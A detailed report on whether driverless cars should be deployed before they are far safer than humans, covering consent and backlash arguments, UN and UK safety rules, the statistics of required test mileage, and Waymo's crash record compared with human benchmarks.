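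Supervised testing therefore undercuts much of Templeton's case for tolerating dangerous cars, but little of RAND's. With a safety driver, the cars can learn without adding much danger. But paying a driver for every car makes it hard to run a large fleet, and slow growth is why waiting does so much harm in RAND's scenarios.

### Backlash

Both arguments assume that early crashes won't turn the public or governments against the technology. Kalra herself doubted this. She told RAND that a major backlash could halt the industry and so cause the greatest loss of life of all. She concluded that the right time to introduce the cars is probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

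Templeton's figures show how easily a backlash could cancel the gain. Suppose an aggressive programme brings the mature fleet forward by one year, but has a one-in-four chance of causing a crash that sets the fleet back by five years. On average, the programme would delay the fleet by three months, resulting in about 2,600 more deaths.

Nobody knows the real odds, and the record is mixed. Uber stopped all its testing after one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in 2018. Several people had died while using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, but Templeton saw no slowdown in Tesla's sales. He expects the worst reaction when the victim is a bystander, especially a child.

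Cruise's closure shows that one crash can help close a company, though the crash may not have been the only cause. According to Zipper, California regulators also fined Cruise for being less than truthful about what had happened. The damage fell mainly on Cruise, and the industry as a whole recovered. Waymo kept operating in the same city and later expanded.

### Consent

Russell raised a different objection in his Carnegie Council interview, that companies were "kind of experimenting on the general public" with immature technology. He thought their motive was good, since about 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year and cutting that by a factor of ten would be a great achievement. But he asked whether it was fair, along the way, to kill a few people who had never agreed to take part.

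The objection also weakens a popular medical argument for moving fast. A neurosurgeon writing in the *New York Times*, whom *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes, compared driverless cars to a treatment so effective that doctors end the trial early because it would be wrong to keep giving anyone a placebo. But the patients in such a trial have volunteered. Templeton also points out that a drug rarely harms people who don't take it, while a car can kill people who aren't using it.

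Defenders of early deployment can answer that human drivers don't ask for consent either. Society lets teenagers drive, although they are among the most dangerous drivers, because they can't become good at it without practice. Kalra made the same comparison in Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*. But a fleet could put thousands of copies of the same inexperienced driver on the road at once. A company can also afford better supervision than most families can.

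Nobody can ask every pedestrian for consent, so the most important question is whether the car adds to the danger they already face. The consent objection is very strong against Templeton's car that is 80 times as deadly as a human driver, because bystanders would bear a large new risk for the benefit of other people in the future. It is much weaker against a car that endangers them less than the human driver it replaces. A car that is 10 percent safer on average might not meet that condition, because a car can be safer on average but more dangerous to pedestrians, as Koopman's examples showed.

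It is also hard to tell whether a car is 10 percent safer before it has driven very far. Kalra admitted to Transport Topics that nobody yet knew how companies would demonstrate it. A rule meant to allow such cars may therefore also allow some that are more dangerous than human drivers.

### Which driving the cars replace

RAND's thresholds are relative to the average driver, but a driverless car saves lives only if it is safer than whoever would otherwise have driven. If sober, attentive drivers are twice as safe as the average, a car 10 percent safer than average would crash 1.8 times as often as they do. Such a car could make the roads more dangerous if it mostly replaced professional taxi drivers. It would save far more lives by mostly taking home people who would otherwise drive drunk than by replacing average drivers.

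Without a driverless car, the passenger might also have taken a train or not made the trip at all. Zipper calculates that if driverless cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers but increased total driving by 30 percent, crashes would rise by 4 percent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Similarly, an 11 percent increase in driving would cancel the benefit of cars that are 10 percent safer. Switching passengers from public transport increases the risk further, because trains and buses are very safe. Robotaxis also add miles when they drive empty.

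Growth in driving is a serious problem if the cars are barely safer than human drivers, but a minor one if they are much safer. Driving would have to grow tenfold to cancel the benefit of a car that is ten times safer. Kalra and Groves include the effect on travel demand in their model, and early deployment still saves more lives in the long run. The growth in driving therefore weakens the case for deploying the first cars more than the case for reaching much safer ones quickly.

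Zipper also complains that the choice between early and late deployment leaves out cheaper ways to save lives, such as devices that stop drivers from exceeding the speed limit, speed cameras, protected cycle lanes and better public transport. Helsinki and Oslo, neither of which had robotaxis, have each gone a full year without a pedestrian or cyclist death. *Selling AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly objects that claims about lives saved by driverless cars draw attention away from other safety measures. Governments can pursue both driverless cars and these other measures, as Zipper accepts, but if human driving becomes safer in the meantime, driverless cars will prevent fewer deaths.

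These objections favour starting with a small fleet of cars that add no risk for bystanders and expanding it as the evidence improves, rather than waiting for a car ten times safer than human drivers. A small fleet limits the harm if the cars turn out worse than expected, and it begins the slow process of adoption that accounts for most of the benefit in RAND's scenarios.

### What the law requires

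On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require a system to be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but they don't require it to be several times safer.

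To show this, a manufacturer must present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough to introduce. According to UN News (2026), it must also run an audited safety management system, monitor the cars after deployment and fit them with data recorders. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the drafters chose this approach over a single performance figure.

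The forum adopted the rules as both UN Regulation No. 185 and a Global Technical Regulation. Under the first, authorities approve vehicles before sale, as they do in the European Union and Britain. The second takes effect only when a country writes it into its own rules. The EU and the United States both supported the package, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*, but that support alone does not change American law.

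In 2017, a German government ethics commission used the phrase "positive balance of risks" to mean that driverless cars should cause less harm than human drivers. Koopman explains that engineers use a similar term, *positive risk balance*, for a car that is no more dangerous overall than a human-driven one. Neither standard sets how many times safer the cars must be, and a car could meet either one and still be more dangerous than a careful human driver.

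In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal government can require a recall if it finds an unreasonable safety risk. That test catches specific faults. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled its software because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. But Koopman points out that the test can miss a car that crashes more often than others for no identifiable reason. A fleet that drove like the average 18-year-old might pass, although it would make the roads more dangerous if it replaced most other drivers.

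Britain has set out its standard in the most detail. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to ensure that their use makes British roads safer overall. The draft principles, in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), set the standard at the same level of safety as such a driver. The public consultation on them closed on 9 September 2026, and the final version is due before Parliament in 2027.

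This is a higher bar than the average driver, since under the draft any comparison with British drivers should use people who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. Based on the American estimate of 3.2 for roads without the main driver faults, the British bar might correspond to a car up to about three times safer than the average driver, though this is only a rough guide because the figure comes from another country. That would still be well below Russell's factor of ten.

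The draft describes this driver by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law and adapting to the weather. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete model, a driver skilled enough to enter training as a driving examiner. The British draft also says that the cars should not disproportionately increase the risk to one group of road users, which is close to Koopman's rule against shifting risk.

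Some respondents asked the UK government to set a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Officials decided against one because crash rates differ between types of road and police records are unreliable in some areas, which left them without a firm benchmark for human drivers. They also expected British trials to be too small to show with statistical confidence whether a car had met the target, and the crash record would arrive only after the government had decided whether to let the car drive.

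## How many miles does it take to show that a car is safer?

The number of miles needed to show that a car is safer than human drivers depends mainly on how rare the relevant crashes are and how much safer the car really is.

### Three divided by the crash rate

Suppose a car crashes at random, an average of *r* times per mile. Its chance of getting through one mile without a crash is 1 − *r*, and its chance of getting through *n* miles is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. When *r* is very small, this is almost exactly e^(−*rn*). That is the chance of no events under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events.

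A car that crashes at a rate of *r* per mile or more has at most an e^(−*rn*) chance of driving *n* miles without a crash. If that chance is 5 percent and the car doesn't crash, statisticians accept with 95 percent confidence that its rate is below *r*. Setting e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20, or about 3, so *n* is about 3/*r*. To show that its rate is below a benchmark *r*, the car must therefore drive without a crash for a distance in which a driver at the benchmark rate would average three.

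Kalra and Paddock applied this to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. They calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the fleet's death rate was at most a tenth of the human rate divides *r* by ten, so the same cars would have to drive 2.75 billion miles without a death, which would take 125 years.

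Fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, enough to cover 275 million miles in 16 months and 2.75 billion in 13 years. It has driven 271 million rider-only miles, close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but says it has not yet driven far enough in its cities for a statistically significant result on deaths. The 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died in a crash involving one of its cars, whoever was at fault. With one death, the required distance rises to 435 million miles.

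The required distance also depends on whether people count deaths, crashes or the vehicles in those crashes. Driverless Future, a website about the industry, objects that one crash can kill several people, so Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths. With figures for 2015, the required distance is then 291 million miles. But neither count matches a fleet's record, which includes every crash involving one of its cars. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed after 100. A fair benchmark therefore counts the vehicles in fatal crashes, which makes the human rate higher and the required distance shorter.

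### Large improvements are easier to detect

No large fleet will avoid crashes forever, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far an imperfect car must drive to show that it is safer than human drivers. If *H* is the human rate and *A* is the true improvement, as a fraction, the distance is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (1 − *A*) / (*A*²*H*)

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 percent, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement. Showing that a car's death rate is 20 percent lower takes 11 billion miles, and showing that it is 5 percent lower takes 215 billion. Small improvements take more miles to detect because the distance depends on the square of *A*, so halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance.

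If a 50 percent chance of detecting the improvement is enough, the car that is 20 percent safer has to drive only 5 billion miles. But *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that about 43 people would die over that distance.

The formula is an approximation that fails when the expected number of crashes is small, as it is for very safe cars. The table instead uses exact Poisson probabilities, with the same 95 percent confidence and at least an 80 percent chance of detecting that a car is safer. It uses the national death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and Waymo's benchmarks for injury crashes.

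| True safety of the car | Events human drivers would average over the distance | Miles, counting deaths | Miles, counting serious-injury crashes | Miles, counting any-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent safer | 141 | 12.9 billion | 670 million | 37 million |
| Twice as safe | 19.4 | 1.8 billion | 93 million | 5.2 million |
| Four times as safe | 7.8 | 710 million | 37 million | 2.1 million |
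| Ten times as safe | 4.7 | 435 million | 23 million | 1.3 million |

In the last row, the car passes if it has at most one crash. Human drivers would average 4.7 crashes over that distance and have a 5 percent chance of passing. A car ten times as safe would average 0.47 crashes and have a 92 percent chance of passing.

These distances are enough to show that the car is safer than human drivers, but not that it is ten times safer. To show that it has at most a tenth as many serious-injury crashes per mile as they do, it would have to drive 143 million miles without one.

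### Injuries before deaths

Crashes with any injury are about 350 times as common as deaths on these benchmarks, so comparing injury crash rates takes about one 350th of the distance. In Atlanta, for example, Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes causing serious injury or death over the 5.4 million miles its cars drove, and its cars had none. Average human drivers would also have none over that distance 30 percent of the time (e^(−1.2)), so this is weak evidence that the cars are safer. But human drivers would also have had about 15 crashes in which an airbag deployed, while Waymo's cars had about one. Average human drivers would do that well only about once in 200,000 attempts.

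Driverless Future argues that results for minor crashes also tell us about deaths, because a car that is much better than people at avoiding minor crashes is unlikely to be worse at avoiding fatal ones. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how much deaths will fall. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses human crash records to assume one fatal crash for every hundred failures, such as lane departures or minor crashes. Those records include crashes caused by drinking and speeding, so the ratio may not hold for a driverless car.

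Waymo's cars have had about 60 injury crashes for each one that caused serious injury or death, compared with 18 for its human benchmark. The figure of 60 is very uncertain because it is based on only about three serious crashes. The ratio could also be lower than the human one. A car that handled ordinary traffic very well but failed to recognise a rare obstacle at high speed would have few minor crashes, and a large share of its crashes would be deadly.

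### New software, new cities and shared faults

The Poisson calculation assumes that the crash rate stays constant, but each software release partly changes how the car drives. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because each release alone would have too few. Suppose a release stays in use for eight weeks, at 4 million miles a week. Over those 32 million miles, human drivers would average 6.7 serious-injury crashes, which is enough to detect a large improvement. But they would average only 0.35 deaths, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 70 percent chance of having no deaths.

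If the cars steadily improve, pooling miles across releases gives a cautious estimate, because old crashes make the current release look worse than it is. Driverless Future predicts steady improvement because each fix reaches the whole fleet. But pooling can also hide a bad release. If 32 million of Waymo's 271 million miles came from a release that crashed three times as often as the others, the overall crash rate would be only 24 percent higher than the other releases' rate.

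Moving to new streets changes the danger even if the software stays the same. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening in San Francisco. During early testing, driverless cars worked in areas where human crash rates were below the county average. After the commercial launch, they drove more in denser areas, and the human crash rate for the places they drove rose to over 30 percent above the average. The paper, whose authors work for Waymo, recommends adjusting the human benchmark to match where and when the cars drive.

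Differences between cities are much larger. In *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared the 50 most populous American urban areas and found that drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 7.5 times the rate of drivers in Boston. A car only as safe as the average Boston driver would therefore look 7.5 times safer than a human when measured against Memphis drivers. The risk of a fatal crash was 6.2 times as high on weekend nights as during the day on weekdays.

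Waymo's public benchmark does not adjust for time of day, because the mileage data it uses are annual averages. Only 1.5 percent of human driving happens between midnight and 4 a.m., the most dangerous hours, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026). If robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, the benchmark's human crash rate is too low and understates Waymo's advantage.

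The calculation also assumes that crashes are independent, which isn't true when cars share a software fault. Suppose a fault typically causes five deaths before engineers find it. At the same average death rate, these groups of deaths occur one-fifth as often as single deaths would, so the fleet must drive five times as far without a death to provide the same evidence, or about 1.4 billion miles instead of 275 million. A company can prevent some of these deaths by grounding the whole fleet after the first crash, but only if it recognises that the fault is shared.

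Companies can also mislead people, or themselves, by picking out favorable results. If a car is no safer than human drivers and a company makes 20 independent comparisons at 95 percent confidence, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will appear to show an improvement. Scanlon and colleagues recommend publishing the benchmarks before the cars have driven far, along with an estimate of when there will be enough miles to use them.

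Outsiders also need to know how far the cars have driven, but IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by insurers, points out that the United States has no national requirement to report mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. This can identify a fleet's weak points but not how often it crashes, because doubling the number of every type of crash would leave the mix unchanged.

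### Evidence other than miles

Other evidence of safety can reduce the distance a car must drive. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* uses Bayesian statistics, which start from how confident people already are and update that confidence as the miles accumulate. In its example, 69 million miles without a death are enough, instead of 275 million.

A simple case gives the same figure. Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and give a 10 percent chance that it is no better. The odds that it is safer are 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1. Reaching those odds takes ln(19/9) / (0.99 × 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles without a death. One death would divide the odds by 100, because a death is 100 times as likely if the car is no better than a human driver. The fleet would then need another 427 million miles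 without a death to offset it.

The shorter distance is therefore only as reliable as the initial 90 percent, which has to come from evidence other than the fleet's own crash record.

Reconstructed crashes are one source of evidence. Waymo recreated in a simulator fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The second result is more informative, because software that doesn't drink or speed would be unlikely to start many of these conflicts.

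Waymo also compares its software with a model of an attentive human driver called *NIEON*, short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". This imaginary driver is sober and already looking at the danger, so it sets a higher standard than the average driver. It has no crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. But engineers can put NIEON and the software in the same situation in a simulator and see which avoids the crash.

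Scanlon and colleagues describe another approach, in which Goodall estimated a crash rate for a "model driver" who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. He adjusted the overall human rate using studies of how much each kind of bad driving adds to the risk.

Reconstructions depend on crash records that contain the important details and on simulated road users that react realistically when the software does something the human driver didn't. Because reconstructions start from crashes that people had, they can also miss mistakes that people rarely make but software might.

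Near misses are much more common than crashes, so measuring how often they happen takes fewer miles. Driverless Future suggests comparing how often human drivers and driverless cars get into dangerous situations, whether or not they crash. When a safety driver takes over, engineers can also simulate what the car would have done otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) counted both real and simulated collisions over 6.1 million miles, enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rates of minor collisions.

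This approach assumes that fewer near misses mean fewer serious crashes. That assumption can fail if engineers reduce the number of recorded near misses without making the car safer. For example, they could reduce hard braking by programming the car to brake less readily.

Simulation can supply far more miles than any fleet can drive, including practice in situations too dangerous to stage on a road. Using those miles to estimate safety assumes that the simulated sensors and road users behave like real ones, and that dangerous situations come up about as often as they do in traffic. Simulated miles also provide little evidence about how a car would handle hazards missing from the simulator.

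A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together. Waymo starts with the claim that its system poses no unreasonable risk, then breaks this down into hazards from the vehicle, its driving behaviour and how the company operates it. The company sets acceptance criteria and tests each new release against them before the cars use it on public roads. This partly solves the problem of changing software, because a new release doesn't have to build up its own crash record first.

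The safety case assumes that the company has identified every important hazard and set strict enough criteria for each. Waymo uses its crash record to check this after deployment, since a low crash rate is evidence that the approval process worked for earlier releases. But if the company overlooks a deadly hazard that arises once in a billion miles, its cars could easily drive 271 million miles without encountering it.

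## How safe are driverless cars now?

Waymo's robotaxis crash far less often than human drivers on the same city streets. They are about 5.6 times safer for crashes that cause any injury and about 19 times safer for crashes that seriously injure or kill someone, although the second figure is based on only three crashes. Waymo's American rivals don't publish the mileage needed for this comparison, so most of what is known about the safety of driverless cars comes from Waymo's fleet.

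### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in five urban areas. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance, based on its benchmark for city streets. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The ranges are 95 percent Poisson confidence intervals, calculated as if the human rate were known exactly.

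| Crash severity | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Times safer | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 5.6 | 4.8 to 6.5 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 5.5 | 4.4 to 6.9 |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 286 | 13 | 22 | 13 to 41 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 19 | 7 to 94 |

In a September 2026 post, Waymo described the last result as "20x fewer" serious crashes. Three crashes are too few to support such an exact figure, and a fourth would have lowered the ratio from 19 to 14.5. A fleet exactly ten times safer than human drivers would average 5.8 serious crashes over this distance and would have three or fewer 17 percent of the time, so the record doesn't yet prove the tenfold improvement that Russell asked for. But even the bottom of the range is above the factor of four to five that Liu and colleagues inferred from their surveys.

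The serious-crash count has stayed low as the miles have grown. The release to March 2026 covered over 220 million miles and showed 94 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, according to Quartz. That again works out at about three crashes, so Waymo's cars seem to have had no new serious crash in the last 50 million of those miles, when human drivers would have averaged about ten. The next release may add one, because a crash in Los Angeles in July 2026 left a woman critically injured. According to Waymo, as reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026), another car struck a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo vehicle.

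Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was parked in a proper space, because police records don't count such vehicles either. It counts an injury as serious only if the police recorded it as serious. When Waymo can't get the police report in time, it marks the severity as unknown, so the count of three could rise later.

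Reported crashes have risen quickly, but so has the distance driven. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 up to early October. Its cars drove about 5 million driverless miles there in 2024 and about 62 million in the following year and a half. That is roughly 14 crashes per million miles in 2024 and at most 6.5 since. Some of the drop comes from NHTSA's decision in June 2025 to stop requiring reports of many crashes that caused less than $1,000 of damage. More than 80 percent of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injury.

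### Differences between cities

The factor of 5.6 for injuries is an average of very different results.

| Area | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | Waymo | Times safer, any injury | Times safer, any airbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 10.1 | 6.1 |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 | 7.9 | 11.9 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | 6.2 | 9.8 |
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
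| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | 2.9 | 4.4 |

Waymo's injury rate varies fairly little between cities, while the human rate in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix. Most of the variation in the multiples therefore comes from differences in the human rate. San Francisco accounted for 30 percent of Waymo's miles but 54 percent of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. If Waymo expanded mainly into places where people already crash less, its overall multiple could fall even if its cars drove as well as before.

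Two of Waymo's three serious crashes happened in San Francisco, where human drivers would have had about 33, and the third was in the Phoenix area. Waymo had none in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten.

### Which crashes the cars avoid

The cars have almost eliminated some kinds of injury crash but have only halved rear-end injury crashes.

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
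|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary (after an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

An earlier peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), found much the same over 56.7 million miles to January 2025. Waymo's rate of injury crashes at intersections was 96 percent lower than the human benchmark, with a confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent. None of the eleven crash types studied was significantly more common among Waymo's cars. The intersection result has since held over nearly five times the distance, so the early finding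 is unlikely to have been due to chance.

Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Without them, its cars would be about nine times safer than human drivers instead of 5.6 times. In many of these crashes, the other driver ran into the Waymo. The airbag counts fit this. A front impact is more likely to trigger a car's airbags than a rear one, and only 13 of the 80 airbag crashes set off an airbag in the Waymo.

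The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed all 45 Waymo crashes between mid-February and mid-August 2025 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 24 of them the Waymo was standing still, and in another seven somebody rear-ended it while it was moving. The reviewer judged other people mostly or completely responsible for 37 of the 45.

Four of the remaining crashes were harder to judge. In three, another vehicle scraped the Waymo while passing it in a tight space. In the fourth, a Waymo in Phoenix braked hard for a cat, and several cars behind ran into the Waymo and each other. The Waymo might have braked more gently if its software had detected the cat sooner, but Waymo's report doesn't give enough detail to tell.

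The last four crashes involved no driving mistake. In three, a passenger opened a door into a passing bicycle or scooter. Two of these were among only seven crashes in the whole set that caused significant injuries. In the fourth, a front wheel came off. These judgements depend on Waymo's own descriptions of the crashes. The company has an interest in wording them favourably, although filing a false report with a federal agency would be a serious risk.

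The review suggests that other people's mistakes limit how safe a car can look when the count includes them. If others were mostly responsible for the same share of all 183 injury crashes, that would be about 150 crashes. Even if Waymo prevented all the rest, its cars would be only 6.8 times safer than the human benchmark. To become ten times safer by this measure, they would have to avoid more of the crashes that other drivers start, or share the road with fewer human drivers.

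Insurance claims come closer to measuring the crashes for which the car is responsible. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison by Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, of liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers. It reports that Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries, or 8 and 12.5 times fewer. Waymo, which worked on the study with Swiss Re, says the study covered 25 million miles. Waymo's advantage is larger in claims than in crashes, as one would expect if other drivers caused most of its remaining crashes.

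### Fatal crashes

By early October 2026, three people had died in crashes involving a Waymo with no human driver. According to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, the Waymo was not considered at fault in any of them.

The first was in San Francisco in January 2025, and NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. An empty Waymo was stopped in traffic when a human driver struck it from behind. The collision involved at least five other vehicles and killed one person and a pet.

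The second happened in Tempe, near Phoenix, in September 2025. Waymo's federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes a car slowing to turn right into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian on the pavement. A motorcycle approaching from behind hit the car's rear left corner, and the rider fell into the road. According to Understanding AI, another car then hit the motorcycle, and the motorcyclist died.

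The third was in Dallas on 7 August 2026. A man stepped into the road, and an SUV going about 35 miles per hour in a 30 zone struck him and threw him about 30 feet into the path of an empty Waymo. According to *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026), the Waymo was travelling at 24 miles per hour when it detected him from about 150 feet away. It began to brake in case he crossed into its lane, and had slowed to about 5 miles per hour when he hit its left rear side. It then stopped immediately, unlike the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

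Most of these details come from Waymo. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* gives a preliminary police account, in which the SUV knocked the man into the other lane and the Waymo then hit him. The accounts differ on whether the man hit the Waymo or the Waymo hit him, but in both, the SUV hit him first. Alvarez reports that police found nobody at fault.

Two of these deaths occurred within the 271.3 million miles to June 2026, a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, with a confidence interval of 0.09 to 2.7. The national rate of 1.10 is well inside that range, so Waymo's true rate could be a twelfth of the national figure or more than double it. The two rates also aren't quite comparable, because the national one includes freeways and rural roads. Dallas can't be added because Waymo's published mileage doesn't cover it.

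Waymo was at fault for no deaths in 271.3 million miles, but that doesn't settle the question either. It shows with 95 percent confidence only that the rate of such deaths is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles. The death rate for human drivers would also be lower if it left out deaths that somebody else caused.

### How fair is the comparison?

Waymo wrote most of the research on its own safety, so independent checks matter. Outsiders can rebuild its figures from federal crash reports and the data it offers for download. The best check so far is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS. IIHS researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant reports from the federal data for 2021 to 2024, then judged which of the remaining crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 81 percent fewer injury crashes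 than human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure of 82 percent. The researchers had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

IIHS found a smaller advantage for Waymo when it also counted less severe crashes. Waymo had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, which makes it about three times safer by this measure. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers. Waymo removed its own comparison of police-reported crashes from its main results page in June 2025 but kept the figures in the downloads. It explained in its release notes that police in California miss many crashes that only damage property, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are.

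That can't fully explain the San Francisco result, because Los Angeles is in California too. Another possible reason is that Waymo drives more in the parts of San Francisco where people crash most. If people on those streets crash 30 percent more often than the human rate IIHS used, the true reduction would be 50 percent instead of 35. Even so, Waymo's advantage in San Francisco seems to be much smaller for minor crashes than for crashes with injuries.

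Waymo also adjusts for unreported human crashes, which raises its injury figure from 3.8 times safer than human drivers to 5.6. In Los Angeles, the adjustment raises the figure from 2.0 to 2.9. It uses a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. But the airbag comparison has no such adjustment and still gives a figure of 5.5, which suggests that the overall result doesn't depend on it.

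#### Average drivers and sober ones

The human benchmark includes drunk, speeding and distracted drivers. Without the main driver faults, American roads might be up to 3.2 times safer. Dividing Waymo's multiples by that figure leaves its cars about 1.7 times safer for any injury and 6 times safer for serious ones. The true advantage over a sober, attentive driver probably lies between these figures and the unadjusted ones, because 3.2 is an upper estimate based on deaths, and drink and speed probably play a larger part in deaths than in minor injuries.

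Waymo replies that its comparison is meant to show how its cars change the existing level of danger. That is reasonable, but judging the cars by the British standard of a "careful and competent" driver requires a comparison with sober drivers, which Waymo can't make without knowing how many miles sober people drive.

Newer cars also have better safety equipment than the average car on the road, which could explain part of a modern driverless fleet's advantage. Swiss Re tested this by comparing Waymo with human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims, so newer equipment accounts for little of the difference.

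Robotaxis sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. That may explain part of the reduction in injuries, but it can't explain the drop in airbag crashes, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

#### Roads, weather and human help

None of the five areas gets much snow, and critics cited by Quartz note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The comparison is fair for those places, because the human drivers in the benchmark face the same streets and weather. But it provides little evidence about winter in Minneapolis or roads Waymo has never mapped.

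The benchmark also excludes freeways, where Waymo has had more trouble. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the construction-zone encounters caused no collisions or injuries (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). So a crash count would not have included them even if the benchmark had covered freeways, although regulators considered them an imminent hazard.

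The crash statistics include the benefit of remote assistance. That doesn't make them wrong, because passengers and pedestrians benefit from the whole service, but it means the statistics can't show how well the software would handle rare situations without help, which is the ability that Russell doubts. Waymo says an independent audit found that its remote assistance programme meets industry best practice.

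### Tesla, Zoox and other fleets

IIHS says that only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, so nobody outside the other companies can work out how often their cars crash.

A crash count means little without the distance driven. IIHS attributed ten police-reportable crashes between 2021 and 2024 to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, including any in cars with a safety driver. The human rate in the IIHS study works out at about four such crashes per million miles. Zoox's rate would be about 2.5 times that if its cars had driven one million miles, but about a quarter of it if they had driven ten million.

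Cruise had 50 such crashes over the same period and Waymo had 89, but the difference could come entirely from how far each fleet drove. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that files reports, but it compares only types of crash, so it can't show which fleets are safer.

In October 2026, Tesla extended the closing time of its robotaxi service in Austin from 10 to 11 p.m. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the main obstacle to running later was avoiding pets that are hard to see in the dark. The service doesn't run during the most dangerous hours on the road, so even if Tesla published its mileage, a fair comparison with human drivers would have to exclude late-night driving.

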